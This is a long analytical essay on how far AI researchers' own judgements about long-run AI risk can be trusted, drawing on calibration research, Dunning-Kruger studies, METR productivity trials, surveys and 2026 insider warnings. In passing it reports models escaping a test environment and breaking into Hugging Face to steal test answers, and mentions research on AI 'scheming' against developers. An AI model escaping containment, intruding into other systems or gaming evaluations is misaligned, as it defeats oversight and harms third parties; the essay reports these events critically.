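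The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when people competent in one field pass judgement on questions in another where they lack competence. A standard example is Linus Pauling, a great chemist who became convinced that large doses of vitamin C could prevent colds and treat cancer. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), Ballantyne points out that many important questions need evidence and skills from several fields, which makes trespassing easy. People may defend themselves by saying that their skills carry over, but they need some knowledge of the new field to tell whether this is true.

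Long-run AI risk is a question of this kind. Whether AI will kill everyone depends on how AI systems work, what companies and governments do with them, and how these will change over decades. The table sorts some of the disputed claims by the knowledge needed to judge them.

| Claim | Who makes it | Relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Language models can't plan in the physical world | LeCun | Machine learning |
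| Breakthroughs will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead | LeCun | Economics, business |
| With proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft | LeCun | Safety engineering, regulation |
| Nobody can keep software free of bugs for a century while it rewrites itself | Yampolskiy | Computer science |
| AI will start improving itself around 2027 | Yampolskiy | Machine learning, forecasting |
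| Training may produce goals that match the intended ones only in familiar situations | Yudkowsky and Soares | Machine learning |
| Businesses will take a long time to reorganise around AI | Narayanan and Kapoor | Economic history |

LeCun is one of the world's leading experts on the first claim, but he has no special authority on the other two. Yampolskiy is within his field when he discusses whether people can prove that software is safe, and much less so when he gives a date. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists, but their main argument is about economic history. Bostrom, a philosopher, is well placed to say what follows if an AI has a certain goal, but not whether training is likely to give it that goal. Both sides have to make claims outside their expertise, because nobody is an expert on the whole question.

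Machine-learning researchers may find it particularly hard to notice when a question falls outside their expertise. A physicist who gives opinions on vaccines knows that medicine is a different subject. But whether companies will turn off a dangerous AI sounds like a question about AI, so someone who feels expert in AI may feel expert in this too. Philosophers and full-time safety researchers can make a similar mistake after years of writing about AI without building any.

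People who make claims outside their field can be right, and the objection to their doing so is stronger for some claims than for others. The COVID-19 survey suggests that general skill with numbers is a poor substitute for knowing about epidemics. But specialists had little or no advantage in their own fields in the 2022 tournament or in Tetlock's study. A superforecaster's opinion is therefore worth considering on when AI will reach some milestone, but probably not on why a particular training method fails.

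### Estimates near 0% and 100%

Researchers who put the chance of catastrophe near 0% or 100% are claiming to know a lot. If a catastrophe requires five independent things to go wrong, someone who gives it a 99% chance must be about 99.8% sure of each. Someone who gives it less than 0.01%, as LeCun reportedly does, should be wrong less than once in 10,000 such judgements. Bailey's results give both groups reason for caution, since the scientists he studied were most badly miscalibrated about events they should have considered nearly impossible.

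An extreme probability can still be reasonable. Someone who has counted a million lottery tickets can give one of them a one-in-a-million chance of winning without being overconfident. Sceptics can defend their extreme estimates by pointing to humanity's long survival, and Yampolskiy can defend his with a comparison to perpetual motion machines. But opponents reject both arguments, and neither side has evidence as solid as a count of tickets.

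The possibility of a basic mistake matters much more for extreme estimates than for moderate ones. If an outsider thinks any researcher's whole approach has a 10% chance of being wrong, and would put the risk at 10% in that case, then a researcher's estimate of 0.1% becomes 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%. This is about eleven times as high. An estimate of 99% becomes 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 90%, which raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1% to about 10%. ESPAI's median of 5% rises only to 5.5%.

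Those two figures of 10% are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could find the right ones. Shlyakhter suggested widening experts' ranges by a safety factor based on past errors in similar forecasts, but there are no past forecasts of AI-caused extinction to use. The psychologist Jon Baron discussed the general problem in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025). He wrote that no mathematical correction will work consistently, but thought that changing how people arrive at their answers might help a lot.

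Most ESPAI respondents allowed for both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so it would be unfair to accuse most AI researchers of this kind of overconfidence. Even Yampolskiy doesn't present the string of nines in his probability estimate as a measurement.

None of the calibration studies above tested AI researchers, so the case that they are overprecise about long-run risk rests mainly on an analogy with other professions. The analogy is fairly good, because physicists, IT professionals, currency forecasters and epidemic experts have all shown the problem, and AI researchers have no more feedback on long-run forecasts than energy forecasters had. However, most of the tests used questions with known numerical answers, while a p(doom) is a single probability for an event that may never happen. Overprecision would give outsiders a reason to distrust certainty on both sides, but not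 to think that the typical estimate is too high or too low.

AI Impacts could replace part of the analogy with a direct test, because it has asked researchers for the years by which various tasks have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of becoming feasible. If researchers are well calibrated, about a tenth of the tasks should become feasible before their 10% dates, and about a tenth should still be infeasible after their 90% dates. The test would take many years, and its results would need careful interpretation, because one unexpectedly fast period of progress could make most of the tasks feasible early.

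## How well do people judge their own skill?

Outsiders often have to rely on researchers' own judgment of which questions they can competently answer, but people's ratings of their own skill match their measured skill only loosely. The best-known finding is the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overrate themselves the most. Psychologists have confirmed the pattern many times but disagree about its cause.

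### Four tests at Cornell

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested students at Cornell University on humour, logic and grammar. For humour, the students rated 30 jokes and were scored on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. Most of the other questions came from preparation guides for law school and teaching exams. In each study the students also guessed their percentile rank, from 0 (the very bottom) through 50 (average) to 99 (the very top).

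| Task | Students | Bottom quarter's actual rank | Rank they gave their ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging jokes | 65 | 12 | 58 |
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 67 |
| Logic puzzles with cards | 140 | 13 | 55 |

The students in the top quarter underrated themselves. In the first logic study, they scored at the 86th percentile but estimated their ability at the 74th.

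Kruger and Dunning found that the weakest logic students wrongly thought they were nearly as good as the strongest. The weakest put their own ability at the 68th percentile, and the strongest put theirs at the 74th. The study didn't find that ignorant people are more confident than experts, as the popular version of the effect claims.

### Why might poor performers overrate themselves?

Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that people often need the same skill to do a task and to judge how well they did it. Someone who doesn't know a grammar rule may break it and then miss the mistake when rereading the sentence. That person has no reason to feel less sure than someone who got the sentence right.

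To test this, Kruger and Dunning invited the best and worst grammar students back a few weeks later and asked them to grade five other students' tests. The grades the worst students gave matched the true scores less closely (an average correlation of 0.37, against 0.66 for the best students). After seeing these tests, the best students realised that others had done worse than they had assumed, and raised their estimates of their own rank. The worst students didn't lower their estimates, even though they had seen better work than their own.

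Their strongest evidence comes from an experiment with the card puzzles. A typical puzzle shows four cards, marked A, 7, B and 4, and a rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The student has to say which cards to turn over to check the rule (A and 4). The bottom quarter of students solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of 10 and thought they had solved 5.5.

Kruger and Dunning then gave a random half of all the students about ten minutes of training in solving such puzzles. In the bottom quarter, the trained students lowered their estimate of their original score from 5.3 to 1.0, and the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Learning the method let people see that their earlier answers were wrong.

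Kruger and Dunning don't expect the effect in every domain. Bad golfers can see their shots go astray, and hardly anyone thinks they can translate Slovenian proverbs. People overrate themselves most easily when they know enough to produce an answer but not enough to see its flaws, and when nothing obvious happens after a mistake. Arguments about long-run AI risk fit this description well, for machine-learning engineers and philosophers alike.

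### The statistical objection

Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that two ordinary facts could produce the same pattern even if unskilled people were no worse than others at judging themselves. One is that most people think they are better than average. The other is regression to the mean. When two measurements are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one will usually be less extreme on the other. Very tall parents, for example, tend to have children who are tall but not quite as tall.

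Suppose that everyone, whatever their skill, follows the same rule in guessing their rank:

estimated rank = 66 + 0.3 × (actual rank − 50)

An average person following this rule guesses 66, which is the better-than-average effect. The 0.3 means that people have some idea of where they stand, but that a 10-point difference in real rank changes their guess by only 3 points. The rule gives these results:

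| Quarter | Average actual rank | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 55 | +42 |
| Second | 37.5 | 62 | +25 |
| Third | 62.5 | 70 | +7 |
| Top | 87.5 | 77 | −10 |

This example closely resembles Kruger and Dunning's results, though every group in it has the same limited insight. The bottom quarter is about four times as far off as the top, because everyone's tendency to guess high adds to the error at the bottom and cancels some of it at the top. In Kruger and Dunning's data the bottom quarter was nearly four times as far off, and they argued that regression alone couldn't explain this because it should make both quarters equally wrong.

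In this example, the pattern should reverse when a task feels so hard that people guess low. If the average guess falls from 66 to 34, the bottom quarter guesses 23, which is only about 10 points too high, while the top quarter guesses 45, which is 42 points too low. The skilled people then seem to lack insight. Burson, Larrick and Klayman reported results like this in 2006: on difficult tasks, the best performers misjudged their rank more than the worst did. The reversal also fits Moore and Healy's finding that people underrate themselves compared with others on hard quizzes.

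Luck makes the effect look larger. Some people in the bottom quarter had a bad day or happened to get questions they couldn't answer, and would do better on a second test. Their self-ratings may reflect their usual performance, which is better than their score suggests.

In 2016 Edward Nuhfer and colleagues showed that even random numbers can produce a version of the chart. If people's guesses have nothing to do with their scores and average 50, the bottom quarter will seem to overrate itself by 37.5 points and the top quarter to underrate itself by the same amount. So such a chart alone can't show that the pattern has a psychological cause.

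Ranks also make the errors look larger than scores do, as an article in Social Science Space points out. In Kruger and Dunning's first logic study, the bottom quarter got 9.6 out of 20 questions right and thought they had got 14.2. They overestimated their score by about a quarter of the test, which is a serious error but sounds much milder than a mistake of 50 percentile points.

In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested whether unskilled people have less insight into their own ability or only appear to for statistical reasons. If they do have less insight, their self-ratings should be more scattered than those of skilled people, or should follow their real ability less closely. The researchers compared the self-rated and measured intelligence of 929 people and found neither pattern to any meaningful degree. They concluded that the Dunning-Kruger effect is mostly a statistical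 artefact.

### What survives?

Ehrlinger (2008), working with Dunning, Kruger and others, answered some of these objections. They estimated the effect of unreliable tests and corrected for it, which made the overestimates smaller but didn't remove them. They also found the pattern outside psychology laboratories, including at a debating tournament, and it persisted when they offered people money for judging themselves accurately. Luck and carelessness are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. These results don't fully answer the worked example, because people might guess by a rule like that one even when the test is perfectly reliable.

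The training experiment is harder for the critics to explain, because regression would not make a random half of the students lower their estimates. But another of Kruger and Dunning's measures is weaker evidence than it seems. Students marked which of their answers were right, and the untrained bottom quarter correctly judged only 3.5 of their 10 answers. These students thought they had solved about six puzzles but had solved almost none, so if they marked six answers as right, they were bound to misjudge about six. The low figure mostly restates their overestimate rather than separately explaining it.

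The best attempt to combine the two explanations is a 2021 study by Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths. They repeated the logic and grammar studies with far more people and compared two mathematical models of how people judge themselves. In both models, a person starts with a general belief about their ability and adjusts it according to whether each answer seems right. Someone who usually gets 13 out of 20, and can't tell how this test went, will sensibly guess about 13 even if they scored 6.

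This model produces the Dunning–Kruger pattern even if everyone is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. But Jansen and colleagues found that the model fitted the data better when they assumed that low performers were worse at this. So Kruger and Dunning's explanation seems to be partly right, although it accounts for less of the pattern than they thought.

Poor performers usually overrate themselves, but the evidence doesn't show that they alone lack insight, and it doesn't justify inferring from people's confidence that they lack skill. There is also no scored test of skill at judging long-run risk, so nobody knows who in the AI risk dispute is in the bottom quarter, and people can't use the Dunning-Kruger effect against their opponents.

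In 2014, Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined the results of 22 meta-analyses, each of which pooled many studies of how well people's ratings of their own ability match their performance. The average correlation was 0.29, so differences in performance account for only about 8% of the variation in self-ratings. People judged themselves more accurately when the question was about a specific skill and when the task was familiar. An AI researcher can therefore probably judge their ability to fix a failed training run more accurately than how well they understand AI risk.

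A correlation measures whether better performers give themselves higher ratings, not whether the ratings are too high. If everyone overrated themselves by exactly 20 points, the correlation would still be perfect.

### Do professionals do better?

When Patricia Cross surveyed college teachers at the University of Nebraska in 1977, 94% said they were above average and 68% put themselves in the top quarter for teaching ability. The 94% could in principle all be right, because a few terrible teachers could pull the average down far enough for nearly everyone else to be above it. But only a quarter of teachers can be in the top quarter, so unless the survey mostly reached the best teachers, well over half of those who placed themselves there were wrong.

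In a 1992 study, Todd Zenger found something similar among engineers at two technology companies. At one company 32% put their own performance in the top 5%, and at the other 42% did. If the engineers who answered were typical of their companies, at least five in six of those who put themselves in the top 5% must have been wrong.

These professionals may have been using different standards. One teacher may think good teaching means clear lectures, and another that it means inspiring students, and each may be excellent by their own definition. Similarly, if an engineer thinks understanding AI means being able to build it, and a safety researcher thinks it means anticipating how it could fail, each could sincerely rate themselves above the other.

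### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

A trial by METR, which tests AI systems, avoided this problem by asking people about something METR could time. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI.

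For every 100 minutes a task would take without AI, the developers expected, on average, to need 76 minutes with it. After the study, they thought they had needed about 80. They had actually needed 119, which means AI had slowed them down by 19%.

Outside experts were even less accurate, although Becker and colleagues described the study to them in detail and paid them more for accurate predictions. Machine-learning experts expected AI to cut the time by 38%, and economists expected a 39% cut.

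The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown would be far from the 20% saving the developers thought they had seen. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other kinds of programming, because most of the developers were new to Cursor, the main AI tool they used, and their projects were large and had strict standards.

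This mistake differs from the one Kruger and Dunning studied, because these developers were highly skilled. They knew how long each task had taken, but since nobody does a task twice, their everyday work gave them no feedback on how long it would have taken the other way.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and that newly recruited developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

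METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

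The developers in the first trial were wrong to believe they were faster in early 2025, but the tools had improved by the time of the later result, and the same belief may well have become true by 2026. The first trial is therefore not good evidence that programmers who feel faster today are mistaken.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording, and the median for speed was 3 times. METR suspects that these answers are too high. Seven people had given at least two answers of 10 times or more. METR could check the public work of two of them, and found that both had overstated the gain.

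METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have learned from the earlier trial to distrust their impressions, so that knowing about the bias helped them correct for it. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

There is better evidence that AI is now speeding up the work of at least one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal test results and staffing data as well as employees' accounts. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace,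 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, the employees who feel that AI is helping them are probably right that it is, even if their individual estimates of how much it helps are unreliable.

### Does knowing more about AI help?

In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues tested whether people who know more about AI judge their own performance more accurately when they use it. They gave 246 people 20 logic questions from law school admission tests, with ChatGPT to help. The participants scored about 3 points higher than people who had taken the same test without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

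Participants with higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their scores less accurately. They may have trusted the tool because they felt they knew how to use it. However, Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy by asking people to rate their own knowledge, so the result may be about people who feel knowledgeable, like those who claimed to recognise invented financial terms in the research on overclaiming. It can't show that real expertise in AI makes self-assessment worse.

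Fernandes and colleagues also fitted a model like that of Jansen and colleagues and found that the usual Dunning–Kruger pattern disappeared, with low performers no worse than high performers at judging their answers. When ChatGPT supplies much of the reasoning, a good score is weaker evidence that the person could have spotted a mistake.

### How AI researchers rate their own field's understanding

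AI researchers have also judged how well other people understand AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that 55% of those asked attributed people's concerns about future risks from AI to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Only 11% chose "almost entirely". The combined share was similar in 2022, at 59%.

The respondents could be correct, even though their answer looks flattering to their own profession. Grace and colleagues suggest that they may have been thinking of the general public, many of whom have mistaken ideas about AI. According to Communications of the ACM, a team at the University of Texas at Austin found that people who think films and television depict AI realistically were more likely to imagine apocalyptic robots or emotional partners than AI that takes jobs or watches people. A researcher who has met many such people could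 reasonably answer "to a large extent".

Even a safety researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 30% could give that answer, because the question was about other people's reasons for worrying. AI Impacts could learn more by asking separately about the public's concerns and those of other AI researchers.

In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether computer scientists are best placed to understand the risks of AI. They give no percentage, but say that similar numbers agreed in universities, companies and the public sector. They found the same for the statement that most people don't understand AI's potential risks, which could mean that people worry too much or too little. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much.

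According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, attributing people's mistrust of a technology to a lack of knowledge. O'Donovan and colleagues say social research has shown that this explanation is flawed, since people may understand a technology well enough and still distrust the companies that control it. When asked an open question about what worried them most, 5.4% of respondents mentioned the public's understanding of AI and 1.6% mentioned whether experts understand it. Because respondents were naming their main worry, the difference doesn't show that the others were satisfied with experts' understanding.

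A flattering belief can be true. Surgeons who say that surgeons best understand the risks of an operation are praising their own profession, but they are mostly right. Arithmetic alone was enough to show that many of the Nebraska teachers had overrated themselves, but it can't settle this question, because one profession can understand a subject better than all the others. Computer scientists are probably best placed to judge how an AI system might fail in training, but probably not how governments would respond. A survey could show where the researchers' confidence is justified by asking about each risk separately and testing what computer scientists and other specialists know about it.

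## Do employers, funding and background shape researchers' views?

AI researchers at companies and at universities give similar estimates of long-run risk, which is evidence against the view that researchers believe whatever their employers want. Their views differ more clearly by the region where they took their first degree, at least on when very capable AI will arrive. Safety researchers differ much more from other AI researchers, but many of them chose the job because they were already worried.

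### Incentives, selection and conformity

People who distrust unworried researchers say these researchers have careers, grants and professional pride to protect. Someone who has spent twenty years building AI may not want to hear that it could kill everyone. Others distrust worried researchers, saying that they went into safety work because they already believed in the danger, depend on donors who share that belief, or advertise their employers' products by calling them terrifyingly powerful.

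These charges involve three different processes. An incentive is a reward for holding or expressing an opinion. A selection effect changes the mix of opinions in a group as people join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Conformity means changing your opinion to match the opinions of people around you.

| Process | Charge against unworried researchers | Charge against worried researchers | Prediction |
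|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Alarm would hurt sales or funding | Donors pay for worry, or fear makes a product look powerful | Opinions follow the money when people change employer or funder |
| Selection | People who fear AI avoid building it, or quit | People join safety teams because they already worry | Recruits hold the group's opinion on their first day |
| Conformity | Colleagues treat worry as cranky | Friends and colleagues all worry | Recruits move towards the group's opinion after joining |

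An incentive can also change what people say without changing what they believe. Their anonymous answers would then differ from their public ones.

Most of the available evidence compares different people at a single time, so it can show that groups differ but seldom why.

### Companies and universities

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that people in industry and academia gave the same median chance, 5%, of extinction or similar disempowerment. Both groups also gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. If commercial incentives lowered researchers' estimates, the industry medians should be lower. People in industry were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes, giving a median of 12.75% to an extremely good one and 30% to one that is good on balance, compared with 10% and 25% in academia.

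This is evidence against a strong effect of employers, but the comparison is crude. So many people answer exactly 5% that two groups can both have that median even if the rest of their answers differ. "Industry" can also mean anything from a company that builds the most advanced AI to a bank that uses AI to detect fraud.

The evidence from the UCL survey is mixed too. Researchers at companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, as you would expect if commercial incentives shaped their views. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that almost no company researchers named environmental harm as their main worry, compared with 2% of those at universities and research organisations. But 7% of company researchers named hype, compared with 4% of the others, even though hype helps their employers sell AI.

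The survey's question about training data is a better test, because stricter rules could cost AI companies a lot of money. Among academics, 47% thought companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train AI on text or images, compared with 43% of industry researchers. The difference wasn't statistically significant. O'Donovan and colleagues report no such comparison for existential risk.

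Neither survey reports safety researchers as a separate group. Field's much smaller survey does, and its seven safety researchers were much less inclined than academics or industry researchers to call catastrophic risks overstated. Type of work therefore seems to predict concern better than type of employer, though people who are already concerned may choose safety work.

Academics have faced a different pressure, and young ones who worried about AI risk had good reason to keep quiet. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares their reaction to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Saphra now calls safety research a "super,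 super hot topic", so the incentive may have reversed.

The median probability that ESPAI respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. If stigma had held down researchers' private estimates, the median should have risen as the stigma faded. This suggests that stigma mostly affected what researchers said in public, though the stigma may not have faded much by 2023.

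Companies can also influence what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. A former researcher there said that OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Transformer names neither source, and they may be the same person. If they are right, OpenAI's published research understates how worried its staff are.

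Pride is harder to measure. One sceptic, discussing *The AI people have been right a lot* on a forum for effective altruists, mentions not wanting to take "the ego hit" of admitting a long-held mistake about AI safety. A safety researcher who had spent a career on an imaginary danger would find that mistake just as hard to admit.

### Region and gender

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, ESPAI respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. In 2023 the Asian group's forecast was 11 years earlier than the forecast for all other regions combined. That gap is nearly as large as the 13-year change in the whole sample's forecast between 2022 and 2023.

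Differences in expertise probably don't explain the regional gap. AI Impacts invited only people who had recently published at leading venues, so both groups had met the same standard. Where people studied as undergraduates, often many years earlier, is also weak evidence of how well they understand current AI. A gap in knowledge would be unlikely to last from 2016 to 2023 among people who read the same papers.

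Citations and years in the field measure expertise more directly, and neither had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts. However, those comparisons were between groups of only about 35 to 65 people, so Grace and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect. The regional comparison was much larger, including 624 people with degrees from Asia and 414 with degrees from North America.

The gap could come from national attitudes to technology, the predictions about AI that people heard when they were young, or differences in the kinds of students who go into AI in each country. Whatever the cause, it changes forecasts by about a decade and probably has little to do with how much people know about AI. The gap doesn't show which group is closer to the truth.

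The regional pattern is less clear for estimates of risk than for timelines. The Asian group's median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% among people with European or North American degrees. But when asked about HLMI's long-run effects, the Asian and North American groups both gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and the Asian group gave a 15% chance of an extremely good one, compared with 10% in the North American group.

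Women in ESPAI generally expected less extreme outcomes than men, whether good or bad. They may have been better calibrated, or just more reluctant to give high probabilities to extreme outcomes. Only about one in ten respondents were women, so the difference has little effect on the overall results.

In the UCL survey, 8% of women named bias in AI systems as their main worry, compared with 4% of men. Women also agreed more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. Drawing on feminist sociology, O'Donovan and colleagues had predicted that researchers from marginalised groups would have different priorities because of their position in society. Background may provide relevant knowledge about bias, since someone who has lost a job to a biased hiring system has learned something about such systems, but it is harder to see what comparable experience would teach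 anyone about extinction.

### The culture of AI safety

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argues that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and others with similar interests have merged into one community. The paper examines four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It argues that the community's recruitment and research reinforce each other.

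They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student concerned about the ethics of AI. The student joins a like-minded group, reads books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, decides to work on reducing AI risk and takes a job at a company that builds language models. Both selection and conformity could affect someone like this, who joined the group because of an existing concern and then read what other concerned people recommended.

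According to Transformer, many prominent AI safety researchers say that Yudkowsky's writing, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, helped persuade them to enter the field. Many therefore probably believed in the danger before they got the job. This is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because most cancer researchers also thought cancer was serious before they chose to study it.

Conformity is a more serious concern, because it can make a weak argument seem widely accepted. Transformer describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who work with, live with and date one another, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Researchers who want to join the AI Alignment Forum, an online discussion site, must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Transformer also quotes a team that worries about studies of "scheming",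 in which an AI secretly works against its developers' wishes. The team points out that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the papers claiming to find such behaviour, and that concerned researchers may read too much into what they see.

Some safety researchers defend their insularity as a way to work quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too slow for AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Both are reasonable explanations for the insularity, but neither shows that the community's members catch one another's mistakes. When someone posted the introduction to Ahmed and colleagues' paper on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, none of the three comments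 addressed its argument.

The charge about donors has some basis. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism more credible and suggests that not everyone who receives the money stays silent. Safety researchers now depend less on such donors. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and investors have put about $268 million into safety startups. If donors' beliefs were keeping researchers worried, those who moved to government funding should gradually become less worried. The startups have their own incentive, because they need customers who think AI is risky.

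### What money does to drug research

The effect of funding on conclusions is much better documented in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers on whether drug and device studies favour the companies that pay for them. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

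Lundh and colleagues report that studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked. If half of independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of its manufacturer's studies would. Manufacturers' studies also had more favourable conclusions, which matched the studies' own results less often. Standard checks for poor methods didn't explain the difference.

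Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports on 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding.

Selection could explain part of this, since companies may mainly fund trials of drugs they already expect to work. Industry studies also don't always find larger benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that they reported smaller benefits in animal tests of statins, a type of heart drug. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the other 28. That difference could be due to chance, but it fits the Cochrane finding that sponsors influence how researchers interpret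 their results.

Estimates of long-run AI risk depend almost entirely on interpretation, so money could affect them even more than it affects drug trials. The direction of the effect is harder to predict, because a drug company wants its drug to work, while an AI company may benefit when its product awes investors and suffer when it frightens customers or governments. Funding from AI safety donors creates a clearer incentive, since a researcher who found that the danger was small would weaken the case for the next grant. But these donors don't profit from danger, and most would presumably be relieved to learn that there wasn't any.

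### Warnings from inside the companies

In 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warned the public about their employers' technology. If pay reliably kept people quiet, such warnings should have been rare.

The 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July included Meta's chief scientist and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog group, said that agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning people should take seriously (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

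Signing required little sacrifice, though. The statement calls for the US government's help but doesn't call for any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Anthropic employees took little risk by signing a statement that Amodei had also signed, and some may have felt pressure to join in.

The timing suggests that events also mattered, since a long-standing selection effect can't explain why so many people spoke up in that month. Shortly before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who signed, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock" even after three years of evaluating AI's abilities.

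Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity this decade. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but he didn't call it fake. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have gained any Anthropic shares. He still had a stake in OpenAI, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

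Giving up money is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

Several colleagues supported him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger estimated the risk at more than 10% within a decade, and that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But all three specialise in AI safety, and employees who thought the risk was tiny had less reason to join the discussion, so these statements don't show what the typical employee believes.

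### Marketing, belief or a self-selected workforce?

Some people took Hubinger's post as fear marketing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that the post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Critics say alarm about AI makes AI companies' products look powerful and encourages regulation that would protect these companies from smaller rivals.

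But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which a company wouldn't usually want to publicize. Transformer describes a subtler strategy called "safety-washing", in which companies warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible ones. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic is "trying its best" could fit this strategy, but Coxon's post doesn't, because he said that neither company was acting responsibly.

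Warnings about AI don't seem to have been good for business that month either. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI shares fell after Amodei and the heads of rival companies called for slower progress. Sam Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's initial public offering. This is only weak evidence against the marketing theory, because share prices move for many reasons and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded yet.

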